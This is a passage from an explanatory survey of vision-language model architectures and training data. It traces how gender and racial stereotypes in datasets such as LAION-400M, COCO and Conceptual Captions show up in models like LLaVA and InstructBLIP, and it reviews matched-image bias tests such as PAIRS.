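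The instruction specifying the answer's format was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." InstructBLIP's training questions often didn't specify a format, and when a user asked it to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual, it answered only "yes". Liu and colleagues also blame InstructBLIP's frozen language model, which left the Q-Former to control the length of the answer.

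A similar instruction made LLaVA-1.5 guess less often. VizWiz is a set of questions that blind and visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, some of which don't contain the answer. When the researchers told the model to reply "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient, its accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. The same instruction might not stop it from guessing whether a person in scrubs is a doctor or a nurse, because the picture can be clear, unlike a blurred photograph of a label, and still not show the person's job. The figures also don't show how many answerable questions the model wrongly refused.

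The new connector puts a simple nonlinear function $g$ between two matrices. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$h_i = W_2\, g(W_1 z_i)$$

Here $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. It lets the effect of one feature in the encoder's vector depend on the others. Without it, the second layer would add nothing, because the product $W_2 W_1$ is a single matrix. Liu and colleagues borrowed the two-layer design from work on training image encoders without labels. It added 31 points on MME and half a point on GQA.

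### More image tokens for each face

The photograph in the earlier example is 4,000 pixels wide, and the face in it is 500 pixels across. If both are square, the face fills 1/64 of the picture and gets about 1/64 of the image tokens.

| Model | Picture width after resizing | Image tokens | Tokens on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 224 | 256 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 | 576 | 9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, nine tiles | 1,152 | 6,561, plus 729 for an overview | about 100, plus 11 |
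| Qwen3-VL, full size | 4,000 | 15,625 | about 240 |

LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder made for 336-pixel pictures, the largest size available for CLIP. The encoder divides a picture into 24 rows of 24 patches, according to *Imp* (2024). To handle larger pictures, Liu and colleagues cut them into tiles, ran the encoder on each tile, and joined the results. Adding a shrunken copy of the whole picture raised the MME score from 1425.8 to 1497.5. This copy could help the model describe people, because a tile's edge may separate a face from the uniform below it.

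LLaVA-1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, followed in January 2024. NVIDIA's *liuhaotian / llava-v1.6-34b* lists higher resolution, a more varied instruction set and new language models, including one with 34 billion parameters, as its changes. In May, the LLaVA project's *LLaVA-NeXT* (2024) described a further move to the LLaMA 3 and Qwen-1.5 language models. LLaVA-OneVision, released that August, accepts up to nine tiles, according to *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026). In the tests in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026), each tile or overview yields 729 vectors.

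Qwen3-VL's encoder accepts pictures of different sizes, so the model doesn't need tiles. The encoder produces more vectors for larger pictures. The figure in the table is for a picture run at full size. Many users shrink large pictures first, because each vector requires computation.

Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 invented much less in detailed descriptions when they raised the resolution to 448 pixels. They suggest that a model learns to invent when its training descriptions mention details too small for its encoder to resolve. If a woman's head covers only four patches, for instance, a description that mentions her earrings trains the model to write about earrings it has no information about. The explanation is plausible, but they published no count of errors in the descriptions. On POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, the higher resolution raised the 13-billion-parameter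 model's scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

A cleaner experiment suggests that higher resolution helps mainly with small print. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (An, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested one encoder at several image sizes with the same language model and data. Going from 336 to 560 pixels raised the score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, from 79.2 to 87.4. The score on POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present in an image, rose only from 88.5 to 88.9. Reading a name badge is more like reading a document than recognizing an object, so newer models should be better at identifying someone's job when the evidence is in writing.

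### What replaced the Q-Former

Most later developers stopped using connectors that reduce every picture to the same small number of vectors. MiniGPT-v2, which the MiniGPT-4 group published in October 2023, dropped the Q-Former. It joins the vectors of four neighboring patches end to end and converts them into one image token with a linear layer. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 also merge patches in fours, but with a two-layer network. The number of tokens grows with the size of the picture, and each token still corresponds to a particular part of it.

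Liu and colleagues give a practical reason for avoiding Q-Formers: they learn more slowly than LLaVA's connector from a similar amount of data, probably because they have more parameters to train.

The mPLUG-Owl group instead changed how the language model handles images. mPLUG-Owl2 (November 2023) kept a set of learned queries but gave the language model partly separate weights for image tokens and text tokens. mPLUG-Owl3 (2024) lets some of the language model's layers draw on the image vectors through cross-attention, so the vectors don't take up space in its input. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision also uses cross-attention, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains.

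If narrow connectors were a main cause of stereotyped guesses, these models should make fewer such guesses. But their encoders, language models and data changed too, so a comparison with MiniGPT-4 would not show whether narrow connectors were a main cause.

### Replacements for CLIP

LLaVA-OneVision replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a Google encoder with about 400 million parameters. SigLIP also learns from web pictures and their captions, but with a different penalty. CLIP makes the captions in a batch compete for each picture. SigLIP treats every pairing of picture $i$ with caption $j$ as a separate yes-or-no question:

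$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-y_{ij}\,(t\,s_{ij} + b)\right)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the picture and the caption, $y_{ij}$ is 1 if they belong together and $-1$ if they don't, and $t$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. The change reduces the computation needed for training but doesn't change the captions, so training still rewards SigLIP, like CLIP, for using apparent gender as a clue.

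Other developers built their own encoders. InternVL3, from another widely used open family, uses one called InternViT, which also receives higher-resolution crops of the picture. An and colleagues chose RICE-ViT for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They object that CLIP and SigLIP represent each picture by one overall vector during training and treat all other pictures in the batch as mismatches, even very similar ones. RICE-ViT instead learned to sort 2.4 billion regions from 450 million pictures into clusters. This might help it represent a stethoscope separately from the person wearing it, though it could also cluster faces by gender or skin color.

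An and colleagues compared encoders by putting each into the same model. At 336 pixels, replacing CLIP with RICE-ViT raised the average on tests of reading text and documents from 52.3 to 56.2. CLIP was slightly ahead on POPE and on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, although they write that RICE-ViT beat CLIP on every test. POPE scores for all twelve encoder versions fell between 88.4 and 89.3, so the choice of encoder made very little difference to whether the model reported absent objects. None of the tests compared how the model described different groups of people.

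### Training the encoder with the rest

Training the encoder has become common since the mPLUG-Owl group did it in 2023. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) started with the SigLIP-2 encoder, trained it further on pictures of varying size, and then trained only the connector on 67 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and pictures.

They compared their retrained encoder with the original SigLIP-2 by attaching each to the same small language model. The retrained encoder raised accuracy on RealWorldQA from 58.7% to 66.1%, with smaller gains elsewhere. An and colleagues found a similar benefit when they took the RICE-ViT encoder out of a finished LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 model and put it into their test model. The jointly trained encoder averaged 64.8 on text and documents, compared with 61.1 for RICE-ViT before joint training.

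The same procedure would suit research on bias. A researcher could extract Qwen3-VL's encoder and compare it with the original SigLIP-2 to see whether the further training added or weakened gender associations.

Qwen3-VL also passes on more of what its encoder computes. In a method called DeepStack, the model takes vectors from three layers of the encoder as well as its final output, converts them with separate connectors $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, and adds the results inside the first three layers of the language model. If $x_j^{(l)}$ is the language model's vector for image token $j$ at layer $l$, and $z_j^{(l)}$ stands for the encoder vectors chosen for that layer, then

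$$x_j^{(l)} \leftarrow x_j^{(l)} + M_l\big(z_j^{(l)}\big), \qquad l = 1, 2, 3$$

The Qwen Team wanted to preserve simple visual features along with more abstract ones. In a trial with an internal model, the average over eleven tests rose from 74.7 to 76.0. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that Qwen's version of DeepStack adds no tokens and no resolution. A face gets the same number of tokens as before, but each can carry more of the fine texture that later encoder layers may discard.

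### Larger training sets, and training by reward

LLaVA-1.5 trained on 665,000 instruction examples, including all 158,000 from the original LLaVA. An and colleagues used 22 million, after an earlier stage of training on 85 million captioned pictures. To balance the concepts in these pictures, a program matched each picture to the nearest of 500,000 concepts and picked pictures with rare concepts more often. In a trial with two million pictures, this method beat random selection on 25 of 27 tests.

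Balancing a dataset across concepts does not balance the groups of people shown within each concept. If women appear in 87% of the pictures that match "nurse", sampling more of those pictures still gives about 87% with women.

Models now write much of this text. An and colleagues used a captioning model to describe all 85 million pictures, and the Qwen Team used a version of Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite web captions. The LLaVA project released captions written by its own 34-billion-parameter model alongside its tests of LLaVA-NeXT (2024). If a captioning model calls women in scrubs nurses, models trained on its captions could learn to do the same.

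Qwen3-VL's instruction set is smaller, at about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. The Qwen Team had other models score the answers, checking, among other things, whether each reflected a correct interpretation of the picture. The usual training formula lacks this check, which is only as reliable as the model doing the scoring.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. It raises the expected reward

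$$J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p(\cdot \mid v, q)}\left[R(v, q, a)\right]$$

where $R$ is the score of answer $a$ to request $q$ about picture $v$. Fixed rules score answers that a program can verify. For open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3 compares the answer with a reference and rewards helpfulness, accuracy and style. An invented clipboard can now cost the model reward, but only if the judge notices it. A judge that shares the assumption that a woman in scrubs is a nurse may let the mistake pass.

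The Qwen Team also used this stage to correct "strong but flawed knowledge priors", meaning expectations that override what the picture shows. Their examples are reading clocks and counting objects that appear in unusual numbers. The expectation that nurses are women is the same kind of flaw, but they don't mention training against it. They also published no scores comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning, so its effect on unsupported claims is unknown.

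### What developers publish, and what they write about people

The LLaVA developers have generally released their training data. LLaVA-1.5 used only public data, and *LLaVA-OneVision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links to the model's training sets. An and colleagues released the captions, instructions, code and weights for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and reported a computing cost of no more than $16,000. A well-funded university group could therefore change the descriptions of people in the data and retrain the model.

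The Qwen Team released Qwen3-VL's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license but did not announce a release of its training data. Some of that data comes from public collections such as COCO and OpenImages, but some is internal, including 30 million pictures of text, so outsiders can't search everything the model learned from.

These developers write very little about how their models should treat people. Liu and colleagues warn that LLaVA-1.5 can invent things and advise caution in medicine and other critical uses. In one of their examples, the model copies the name, address, sex and hair color from a specimen driving license, but they don't discuss when a model should refuse to identify someone. An and colleagues list the main topics in their captions, and one topic includes "headshot", "friendliness" and "trustworthiness". Some captions may therefore infer character from a portrait,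 but words can share a topic without describing the same picture.

The Qwen Team removed examples that might produce harmful content, but did not define harm to people, describe any filter for pictures of them, or state a policy on naming a person from a face. None of these three reports includes a fairness evaluation, though the developers may have run some privately. None repeats the warnings about inherited bias that came with LLaVA and InstructBLIP in 2023.

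Outside researchers have done some of this work. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open models, including versions of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2, and found strong gender differences in the personality traits that all of them assigned to people. The method compares the probability that a model answers "yes" for pictures of women and for pictures of men. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally withhold these probabilities.

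## What the training data says about people and how it was written

A model that calls a woman in scrubs a nurse could have learned to do so at several stages of training. Its image encoder was trained on captions from web pages. Later stages used captions by paid annotators and answers generated by language models, both of which added guesses.

### Labeling the people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M, released in 2021, is a public list of about 400 million web pictures captioned with their alt text, the short descriptions that web pages store alongside pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every person in it. Some pictures had disappeared from the web, so they recovered 376 million pictures with their captions. A detection program drew boxes around people, and the researchers dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels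 because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. One person checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

The labels came from other models. Three open vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.6, sorted three million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labeled the same way, and ran it on every box. For race and ethnicity, they used seven groups. They searched the captions for countries and other terms related to each group, had the same three models label seven million of the matching pictures, and trained a second classifier on cases where the models agreed.

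Two people then labeled 648 pictures as a check. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 between people and the classifier. If chance would produce 20% agreement, a kappa of 0.654 means the two people agreed on about 72% of the pictures. The classifier agreed with people almost as well as the two people agreed with each other, but people often disagreed, especially about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. People and the classifier never confused men with women, though the classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

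Such guesses could inflate the results. A classifier that labels a half-hidden person female because of an apron will count too many women in pictures with captions about kitchens. The race labels have a similar weakness because the pictures used to train that classifier were chosen by place names in their captions. If many pictures with Middle Eastern place names are news photographs, the classifier could learn to rely on the style of news photographs as well as on faces. The comparison with human labels makes very large errors of this kind unlikely, but it covers only 648 pictures.

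About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier labeled about 28% of boxes White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. It found no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes.

### Crime, tone and topic

Girrbach and colleagues next took the pictures whose captions contain any of 63 words related to crime. For each group $g$ they compared its share of these pictures with its share overall:

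$$\Delta_g = \frac{P(g \mid \text{crime word})}{P(g)} - 1$$

The share of pictures showing people who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher among pictures with crime words than among all pictures. With that increase, a group that appears in 2% of all pictures would appear in about 6% of those with crime words. The share rose by 57% for men, 51% for people who looked Black, and between 13% and 20% for people who looked Latino, Southeast Asian or South Asian. It fell by 22% for both people who looked White and people who looked East Asian.

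The person in such a picture may be a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, and a word count can't distinguish them from a suspect. CLIP's training doesn't separate them either, because it only rewards matching a picture with its caption. An encoder could therefore learn to link a type of face with crime from pictures of people who committed no crime.

The captions also differed in tone. Excluding captions that a word-list program rated as neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for pictures of women. Among racial groups, pictures of Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%.

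The researchers also had the open model InternVL3-8B describe each person and looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault for Black men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for White women. These topics are weaker evidence about the web captions than the crime count is, because InternVL3's own associations may have shaped the descriptions.

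### How well the captions predict a model's gender bias

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether a model's bias follows the bias in its data. They used 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word $c$, they took the captions containing it whose pictures show only women or only men. If there are $F_c$ pictures of women and $M_c$ of men, the share of women is

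$$b(c) = \frac{F_c}{F_c + M_c}$$

They then measured how CLIP models trained on LAION-400M represent the same word. Let $\mu_{\text{women}}(c)$ be the average similarity between the word's vector and the vectors for a set of test pictures of women, and $\mu_{\text{men}}(c)$ the same average for pictures of men. The model's bias for the word is

$$d(c) = \frac{\mu_{\text{women}}(c) - \mu_{\text{men}}(c)}{s_c}$$

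where $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the similarities over all the test pictures. A positive $d(c)$ means that the word is closer to pictures of women. Finally, they fitted a straight line, $d(c) \approx \alpha + \beta\, b(c)$.

$R^2$, the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other sources. The researchers also had two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, make 100 pictures for each word, and used the share of women as the measure of bias. For these, $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63. They summarize the results by saying that the captions predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

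That summary is easy to misread, because $R^2$ describes differences between words, not the total amount of bias. Suppose that women make up 60% of the nurses and 40% of the doctors in the captions, but 70% and 30% in a model's output. If every other word fell on the same line, $R^2$ would be 1, yet the model would have doubled each departure from an even split. A model can have a high $R^2$ whether it copies, exaggerates or weakens the bias in its data.

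A good fit also doesn't prove that these captions caused the bias. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, and the counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Gender patterns are probably similar across large web collections, so the counts might also predict the bias of a model trained on neither. The test covers only gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the tested words with people who weren't White.

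An audit can establish that certain words and appearances occur together in a dataset, but to show that a given model learned the association from those captions, a researcher would have to change them, retrain the model and compare the two versions. The CLIP result also concerns a network's internal vectors, and studies in the survey by Lee and colleagues found that bias there does not always appear in the output. LLaVA's answers are even less directly tied to those vectors, since a connector and a language model process the encoder's output to produce the text.

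### Which of the four models learned from LAION

LLaVA has the weakest connection to LAION-400M. Its frozen encoder comes from OpenAI, which never specified the source of its training pictures, as Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They tested OpenAI's CLIP and three related models on photographs of faces from a set balanced by race and gender, and found substantial gender and racial bias. For the word "terrorist", for example, the results were mostly Middle Eastern men. They found the same stereotypes in a large public dataset used for other CLIP models. That makes a similar origin plausible for the bias in OpenAI's encoder, but nobody outside the company can check.

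mPLUG-Owl has the most direct connection. It starts from the same OpenAI encoder, but Ye and colleagues trained that encoder further on LAION-400M and other caption sets. Any association between faces and crime words in LAION could have changed the encoder itself.

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use an encoder from EVA-CLIP, and their documented link to LAION is the Q-Former. Of the 129 million pictures that Li and colleagues used to train BLIP-2, 115 million came from LAION-400M. But the Q-Former did not learn from all the captions in the audit, because a filter selected from both web captions and machine-written ones. A caption about a court case was probably often dropped in favor of "a man in a suit". The filter may have weakened the link between appearance and crime, while adding whatever bias the captioning model and CLIP had. Zhu and colleagues also used LAION pictures to train MiniGPT-4's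 linear layer.

### Conceptual Captions turns names into jobs

Every model in the comparison trained at some stage on Conceptual Captions, Google's set of 3.3 million web pictures, though LLaVA used only part of it, in its caption stage. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three crowd workers label each of 35,347 people in a sample of the set's pictures. The workers labeled 63.6% of the people as men, 35.1% as women and 62.5% as White. They agreed closely on gender (kappa 0.89) but only moderately on ethnicity (0.41).

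The pictures also show men and women doing different things. Workers chose "posing" for 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men, and "sports" for 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men. A model trained on such pictures has more chances to learn words for women's appearance and men's actions. The exact figures may not hold for LLaVA, whose developers selected 595,000 of the pictures by the phrases in their captions.

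Google replaced names in the captions with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". The same replacement would turn the name of a politician or a singer into a job title. A model trained on these captions learns fewer names, but it also learns to state jobs that the picture doesn't show. A photo of a man in a dinner jacket doesn't show whether he is an actor or an accountant, yet training rewards the word "actor".

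### COCO and the guesses of human captioners

Before web collections became common, most captioning research used COCO, released in 2014, which has five captions by paid annotators for each picture. It was collected much more carefully, but it is no better balanced. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2021) used the gender words in the captions to label pictures of one person, and counted about three men for every woman. Across COCO's 80 kinds of object, men appeared in an average of 65% of the pictures labeled as showing a man or a woman, and 90% of the kinds appeared more often with men. Of the pictures with surfboards, 90% showed only men.

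Captioning models of that period learned these patterns. Tang and colleagues built a test set of 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, in which each object appeared about equally often with each gender. The models got the person's gender wrong 7.7% of the time on average on the ordinary test pictures and 12.1% on the balanced ones, where the rate was 16.7% for women and 7.7% for men. One model described 26.8% of the women as men and still scored well on caption quality, because one wrong gender word barely changes those scores.

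The ratio of men to women suggests that COCO is less balanced than Conceptual Captions. COCO has 2.0 men for each woman (47.4% men and 23.7% women), while Conceptual Captions has 1.8. Garcia and colleagues conclude the opposite because the gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points in Conceptual Captions and 23.7 in COCO. COCO's gap is smaller because more of its people have neither label. LAION-400M has about 1.2 men for each woman, although the counting methods differ too much for a strict ranking.

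Human captioners also write things they can't see. One COCO picture of a fire hydrant in snow has the caption "This city has had a very hard winter with snow." Another picture shows people beside a car with luggage around it, and an annotator wrote that the car was "being packed for a trip". Such guesses are reasonable and common, but a model trained on the captions learns to write about history and intentions as if they were visible.

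Dai and colleagues tested InstructBLIP on Flickr30k, another set with five human captions per picture, which they had kept out of training. They scored the model's captions by their similarity to the human ones, so a model can raise its score by making the same guesses as the annotators.

### How GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's answers without the pictures

LLaVA's instruction data is built on COCO. For each picture, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each. GPT-4 never received the picture, but the prompt for conversations told it to answer as though it were looking at one. The researchers also gave it a few hand-designed examples, which were the only human-made part of the process.

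The picture of the car and the luggage shows how details enter the descriptions. The five captions mention a group of people, a black vehicle, an underground parking area and the attempt to fit in all the luggage. The boxes cover three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and several cars. The table compares some claims in GPT-4's description with the captions and boxes it was given.

| Claim in the description | Basis in the captions and boxes |
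|---|---|
| There are three people | Three boxes labeled "person" |
| One is near the left side of the vehicle, one in the middle and one on the right | The boxes are centered about 39%, 75% and 89% of the way across the vehicle |
| They are packing for a trip | One annotator's guess |
| All three are working together | None; the captions don't say who is taking part |

One of the three people has a bounding box less than a quarter as tall as the largest. This person could be helping from behind the car or a stranger walking past in the distance. GPT-4 wrote that all three were working together, which may be true, but the coordinates don't show it. LLaVA then trained on that sentence as a correct answer to a request for a description, and so learned to explain in its descriptions how people relate to one another and what they plan to do.

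A hand-designed example has the same tendency. One caption reads, "A skier looks at mountains while standing near a trail sign." In the model answer, the skier is "enjoying the beautiful mountain scenery", although none of the five captions mentions a feeling. The same example also contains a careful answer. When the user asks whether this is cross-country or downhill skiing, the reply is that it's impossible to tell from the photo, though cross-country is more likely.

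For an ambiguous picture of a person in scrubs, Fraser and Kiritchenko would accept the reply that the picture doesn't show whether this is a doctor or a nurse. Such replies should be rare in LLaVA's training conversations, because GPT-4 was prompted to ask only questions that it could answer with confidence. The prompt allowed questions about things clearly absent from the picture but ruled out questions about uncertain details.

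The method also allows stereotypes to enter the training data through text alone. If a caption says "a woman in a kitchen", GPT-4 has the person's gender but no other information about her. Any systematic difference between what it adds for a woman and for a man must come from the captions, the boxes or its own associations with the words. LLaVA would then learn to associate those additions with pictures of women. Researchers could easily test this by swapping the gender words in the captions, rerunning the prompt and comparing the answers. Racial stereotypes would enter less often this way, because GPT-4 can respond to race only when a caption mentions it.

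### Descriptions by MiniGPT-4, and templates for InstructBLIP

MiniGPT-4 generated training text from the pictures themselves. Zhu and colleagues took 5,000 pictures from Conceptual Captions and prompted their half-trained model to describe each in as much detail as possible. If a description had 80 tokens or fewer, they prompted the model to continue and joined the two parts. This risked adding false details, because the model was prone to inventing things and a plain portrait may not contain 80 tokens' worth of visible detail.

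ChatGPT then edited the text without seeing the pictures. Zhu and colleagues prompted it to remove repetition and meaningless characters and to complete broken sentences, so it could make an invented detail read better but could not detect one. They then checked the results by hand and kept about 3,500 descriptions. They say they verified that each one was correct, but the corrections they describe involve removing apologies and surplus words. It is unclear whether they would have corrected a description that called a woman in scrubs a "nurse".

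For InstructBLIP, Dai and colleagues turned existing academic datasets into instructions without writing new answers. They added 10 to 15 templates for each type of task, such as "Write a short description for the image." The answer to that request could be a COCO caption exactly as the annotator wrote it. Other templates reverse the task and ask the model for a question that fits a given answer. Short human answers leave little room for invented details, such as a clipboard or a shared holiday plan, but also little room to express doubt. If an annotator guesses a person's job in one word, that guess becomes the whole correct answer. InstructBLIP's training mixture also includes the GPT-4 answers from LLaVA, so it contains some of their guesses too.

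### Counting gender words beside occupations

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ModSCAN*, searched the 558,000 captioned pictures used in training LLaVA-1.5. The text contains 27,837 words for men and 30,958 for women, so women are slightly ahead overall. The researchers then counted gender words in the texts that mention each of ten occupations and ten descriptions. With $m$ words for men and $f$ for women, the bias score is

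$$\left| \frac{m}{m+f} - \frac{1}{2} \right|$$

It runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when all the words are of one gender. The table gives some of the results.

| Word | Mentions | Words for men | Words for women | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 653 | 43 | 104 | 0.21 |
| Housekeeper | 15 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Cook | 2,041 | 49 | 80 | 0.12 |
| Pilot | 246 | 38 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Firefighter | 178 | 15 | 8 | 0.15 |
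| Attractive | 170 | 10 | 57 | 0.35 |
| Illegal | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

The results for "nurse" and "attractive" are too lopsided to be chance, but many of the others rest on very few words. The maximum score for "illegal" comes from only three, and three words drawn at random from this dataset's gender words would all have the same gender about a quarter of the time, so that score means almost nothing. The result for "firefighter" could also be chance.

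Word counts also don't show whom a word refers to. In a caption such as "a nurse helps a man to stand", "man" adds to the male count for nurses, though it describes the patient. Errors like this would make nursing look less female than it is in the captions. Counts for "cook" as an occupation have a different problem, because the word is often a verb.

Jiang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 associates "nurse", "housekeeper" and "attractive" more with women than with men, as do its training captions. The model may have learned this from the captions, but its encoder and language model were also trained on other data that probably lean the same way. Repeating the count on LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples could be more informative, because the language model that writes the answers was trained directly on those GPT-4-written sentences, while only the connector was trained during the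 original LLaVA's caption stage.

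## Tests with matched images that differ only in the person shown

In the captions used to train LLaVA-1.5, "nurse" appears with words for women far more often than with words for men. Tests with matched images can show whether models repeat such associations when only the person's apparent demographic group changes.

### PAIRS and the four models from 2023

Fraser and Kiritchenko used this method on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl. Their set of matched images, PAIRS, shows each of 50 scenes four times, with a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They made the 200 pictures with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. For each scene, they produced one acceptable picture and then requested close variations with a different person. They checked the results by hand and accepted small background differences that would not change how a human viewer understood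 the scene.

Twenty scenes show people at work who could have either of two jobs, one held mostly by men in the United States and the other mostly by women. The models had to choose between the two. An answer naming the male-dominated job scored 1, the female-dominated job $-1$, and a refusal or any other answer 0. With three runs and two races, each model gave 120 answers about men and 120 about women. If $n_+$ answers score 1 and $n_-$ score $-1$ out of $N$, the average is

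$$\text{score} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}$$

A model that picks the male-dominated job 70 times, picks the other job 40 times and refuses 10 times scores 0.25.

All four models scored higher for men than for women, and each difference was statistically significant. The models tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. They also tended to call men with headsets system administrators and women with headsets receptionists. Each model gave only six answers per gender for each scene, so the evidence for the average difference is much stronger than the evidence for any one pair of jobs.

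Another 20 scenes show everyday activities, such as cooking or riding a bus. The models answered five questions about status for these scenes, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor. Three of the four models tended to give white people higher status, and the difference was significant for mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP. All four models more often placed white people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city, but differences in education and in who was the boss were small and mixed.

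The models also differed in how often they refused to choose:

| Questions and people shown | mPLUG-Owl | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, men | 12% | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Occupation, women | 12% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Status, white people | 17% | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| Status, Black people | 13% | 38% | 0% | 15% |
| Crime, white people | 12% | 22% | 7% | 15% |
| Crime, Black people | 13% | 18% | 10% | 17% |

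InstructBLIP almost never refused questions about jobs or status, which fits its training on short answers with little room to express doubt. MiniGPT-4 refused about two in five of the status questions. Each refusal counts as zero, which shrinks the measured gap between groups, so a small gap can result from frequent refusals as well as from even-handed choices. For example, if MiniGPT-4's remaining answers favored white people by 0.20, its reported gap would be only about 0.12.

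### Forced choices and free text about crime

The last ten scenes have both a criminal and an innocent reading. A person in a ski mask could be a robber or a skier, and a person opening a window could be a burglar or the homeowner. When the models were made to select one reading, none showed a statistically significant difference between Black and white people.

Fraser and Kiritchenko then gave the models six open-ended prompts about the same pictures, including requests for a detailed description, a character's backstory and five keywords for how Americans see such people. They looked for words that the models used unusually often for one group, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

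$$\text{PMI}(w, g) = \log \frac{P(w \mid g)}{P(w)}$$

Here $P(w \mid g)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in texts about group $g$, and $P(w)$ is its frequency in all the texts. If "prisoner" makes up 6 in 10,000 words about Black men and 2 in 10,000 words overall, its PMI for Black men is $\log 3$.

In this analysis, the models treated the groups differently. In a scene showing a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime or prison, three did so for the white man, and none for the white woman. Writing as the white woman, mPLUG-Owl wrote that the orange suit made her feel like "a hard worker and professional". In a courtroom scene, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA sometimes associated the Black man with crime, and InstructBLIP and LLaVA did so for the Black woman, but no model did so for either white person. However, in the ski mask scene, MiniGPT-4 described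 only the white man as suspicious and criminal.

mPLUG-Owl also invented a gun in pictures of Black people, both in the ski-mask scene and in one with a baseball bat. Here the invented object depends on perceived race, so the description is both false and biased. Two scenes and one model are too little to estimate how often this happens.

The two formats may disagree partly because the forced-choice score combines men and women, while the word analysis separates them. Suppose a model picks the criminal label in 50% of its answers about Black men and 30% of its answers about everyone else. With 60 answers per race, split evenly between men and women, it would pick that label 24 times for Black people and 18 times for white people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

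The question "Is this a burglar or a homeowner?" also mentions crime for every picture, so the answer shows only which label the model prefers once crime has been raised. An open-ended prompt tests whether the model brings up crime on its own, and asking for a long story gives it many chances to do so. But free text also gives researchers thousands of words to compare, and some will differ between groups by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the jumpsuit result, because all four models agreed, but it is more plausible for a word that only one model used in one scene.

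The models' innocent descriptions also differed depending on the person shown. The models often mentioned that a person was Black but did not mention that a person was white. In LLaVA's descriptions, a Black male runner grew up in a low-income neighborhood, while a white female runner had two successful parents and went to a private school.

Fraser and Kiritchenko want answers to forced-choice questions to ignore race, but they are less sure what an unbiased story would look like. They note that critics of "colorblindness" consider ignoring race a poor response to racism, because it can hide real discrimination. A story could reasonably mention obstacles that a Black character faces. They also point out that an invented person's biography has less value than a real person's account, and may not be worth the risk of spreading a stereotype.

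### Rare outputs in 57 million answers

With 200 pictures, researchers can miss outputs that appear once in several hundred answers. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used 171,000 pictures from a collection called SocialCounterfactuals. The image generator Stable Diffusion made the pictures, which show people in various occupations. Each matched set varies two attributes at once:

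| Attributes varied | Sets | Pictures per set |
|---|---|---|
| Six races and two genders | 7,936 | 12 |
| Five physical characteristics and two genders | 5,052 | 10 |
| Five physical characteristics and six races | 836 | 30 |

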